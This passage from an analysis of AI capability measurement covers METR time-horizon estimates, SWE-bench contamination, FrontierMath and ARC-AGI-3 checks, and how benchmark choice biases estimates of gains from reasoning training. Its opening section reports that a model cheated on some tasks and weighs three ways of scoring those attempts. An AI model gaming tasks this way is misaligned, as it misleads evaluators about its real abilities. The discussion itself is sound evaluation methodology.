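| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings. At the fast rate of one doubling every 89 days, that is more than a year of progress. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Taken alone, this model would fall well below her range by the first method and far above her median by the other two.

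Each of the three methods has some bias. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate the horizon. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no results for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR's standard method is the most consistent with its earlier figures, but METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI supplied that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

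### Contamination

A model may also have seen the questions or answers during training. This is a particular risk for SWE-bench Verified, because its problems come from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The test used versions without extended reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning models recall more.

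The clearest evidence from a reasoning model is in GPT-5.2's chain of thought. The tests for one problem require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software and decided to add it. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

If a reasoning model and its base share pre-training, both were trained on the same leaked material at that stage. But a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to recall a partly memorized detail and work out what it implies, as GPT-5.2 did. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning could therefore come from better use of leaked answers, though nobody has measured how much.

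GPT-5 Pro's results on FrontierMath give less cause for concern. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version of Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro did better on the withheld problems, solving five of the 20 (25%) against three of the 28 (11%), although eight solved problems is a small sample.

ARC Prize checks for contamination by comparing scores on its public and semi-private games. It says the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the semi-private ones, so an uncontaminated model should do worse on them. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and an official 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This could mean the model had become familiar with the public games, but the 5.5-point gap is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize accepts when it verifies outside entries.

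### Which tests people choose

Even sound tests can give a one-sided picture. In their Epoch AI analysis, Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models with those of their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark where Epoch AI had suitable pairs. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others.

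Reasoning models far exceeded the older trend on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics benchmark, but barely exceeded it on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photo was taken, and on a creative-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur. Ho and Berg suggest that mathematics gained more because its answers are easy to check and developers have worked harder on it. Weak image recognition may also hold models back on GeoBench.

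These explanations don't fit every case. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another benchmark that uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for many creative answers to open questions, o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a much larger model known for its writing. Ho and Berg think that their explanations are roughly right but that it's still hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given test.

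Benchmarks almost certainly over-represent easily checked tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in several hours. Being text-only and easy to grade also makes a task convenient for reasoning training. The share of benchmarks that improved is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real work that would improve.

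Ho and Berg acknowledge this selection bias. They reply that most of the benchmarks still improved, a broader effect than many earlier post-training methods had, and that Epoch AI chooses benchmarks for their importance to AI progress or their economic relevance. They also point to OpenAI's efforts to extend the training to tasks that are hard to check. This is a good answer to the charge that reasoning training helps only with mathematics puzzles. It doesn't support a tenfold gain outside mathematics and science, because Ho and Berg calculated compute equivalents for only three tests, and a 5-point improvement elsewhere could correspond to a much smaller factor.

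The mixture of tasks has a large effect on any average. Suppose the gain is a factor of 10 on tasks that a program can check and 1 (no gain) on all others. If 90% of a benchmark collection is checkable, the average gain (a geometric mean, since these are factors) is 10^0.9, or about 8. For a job with 30% checkable tasks, it is 10^0.3, or about 2. Even tasks with automatic scoring don't all benefit equally. For example, Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML.
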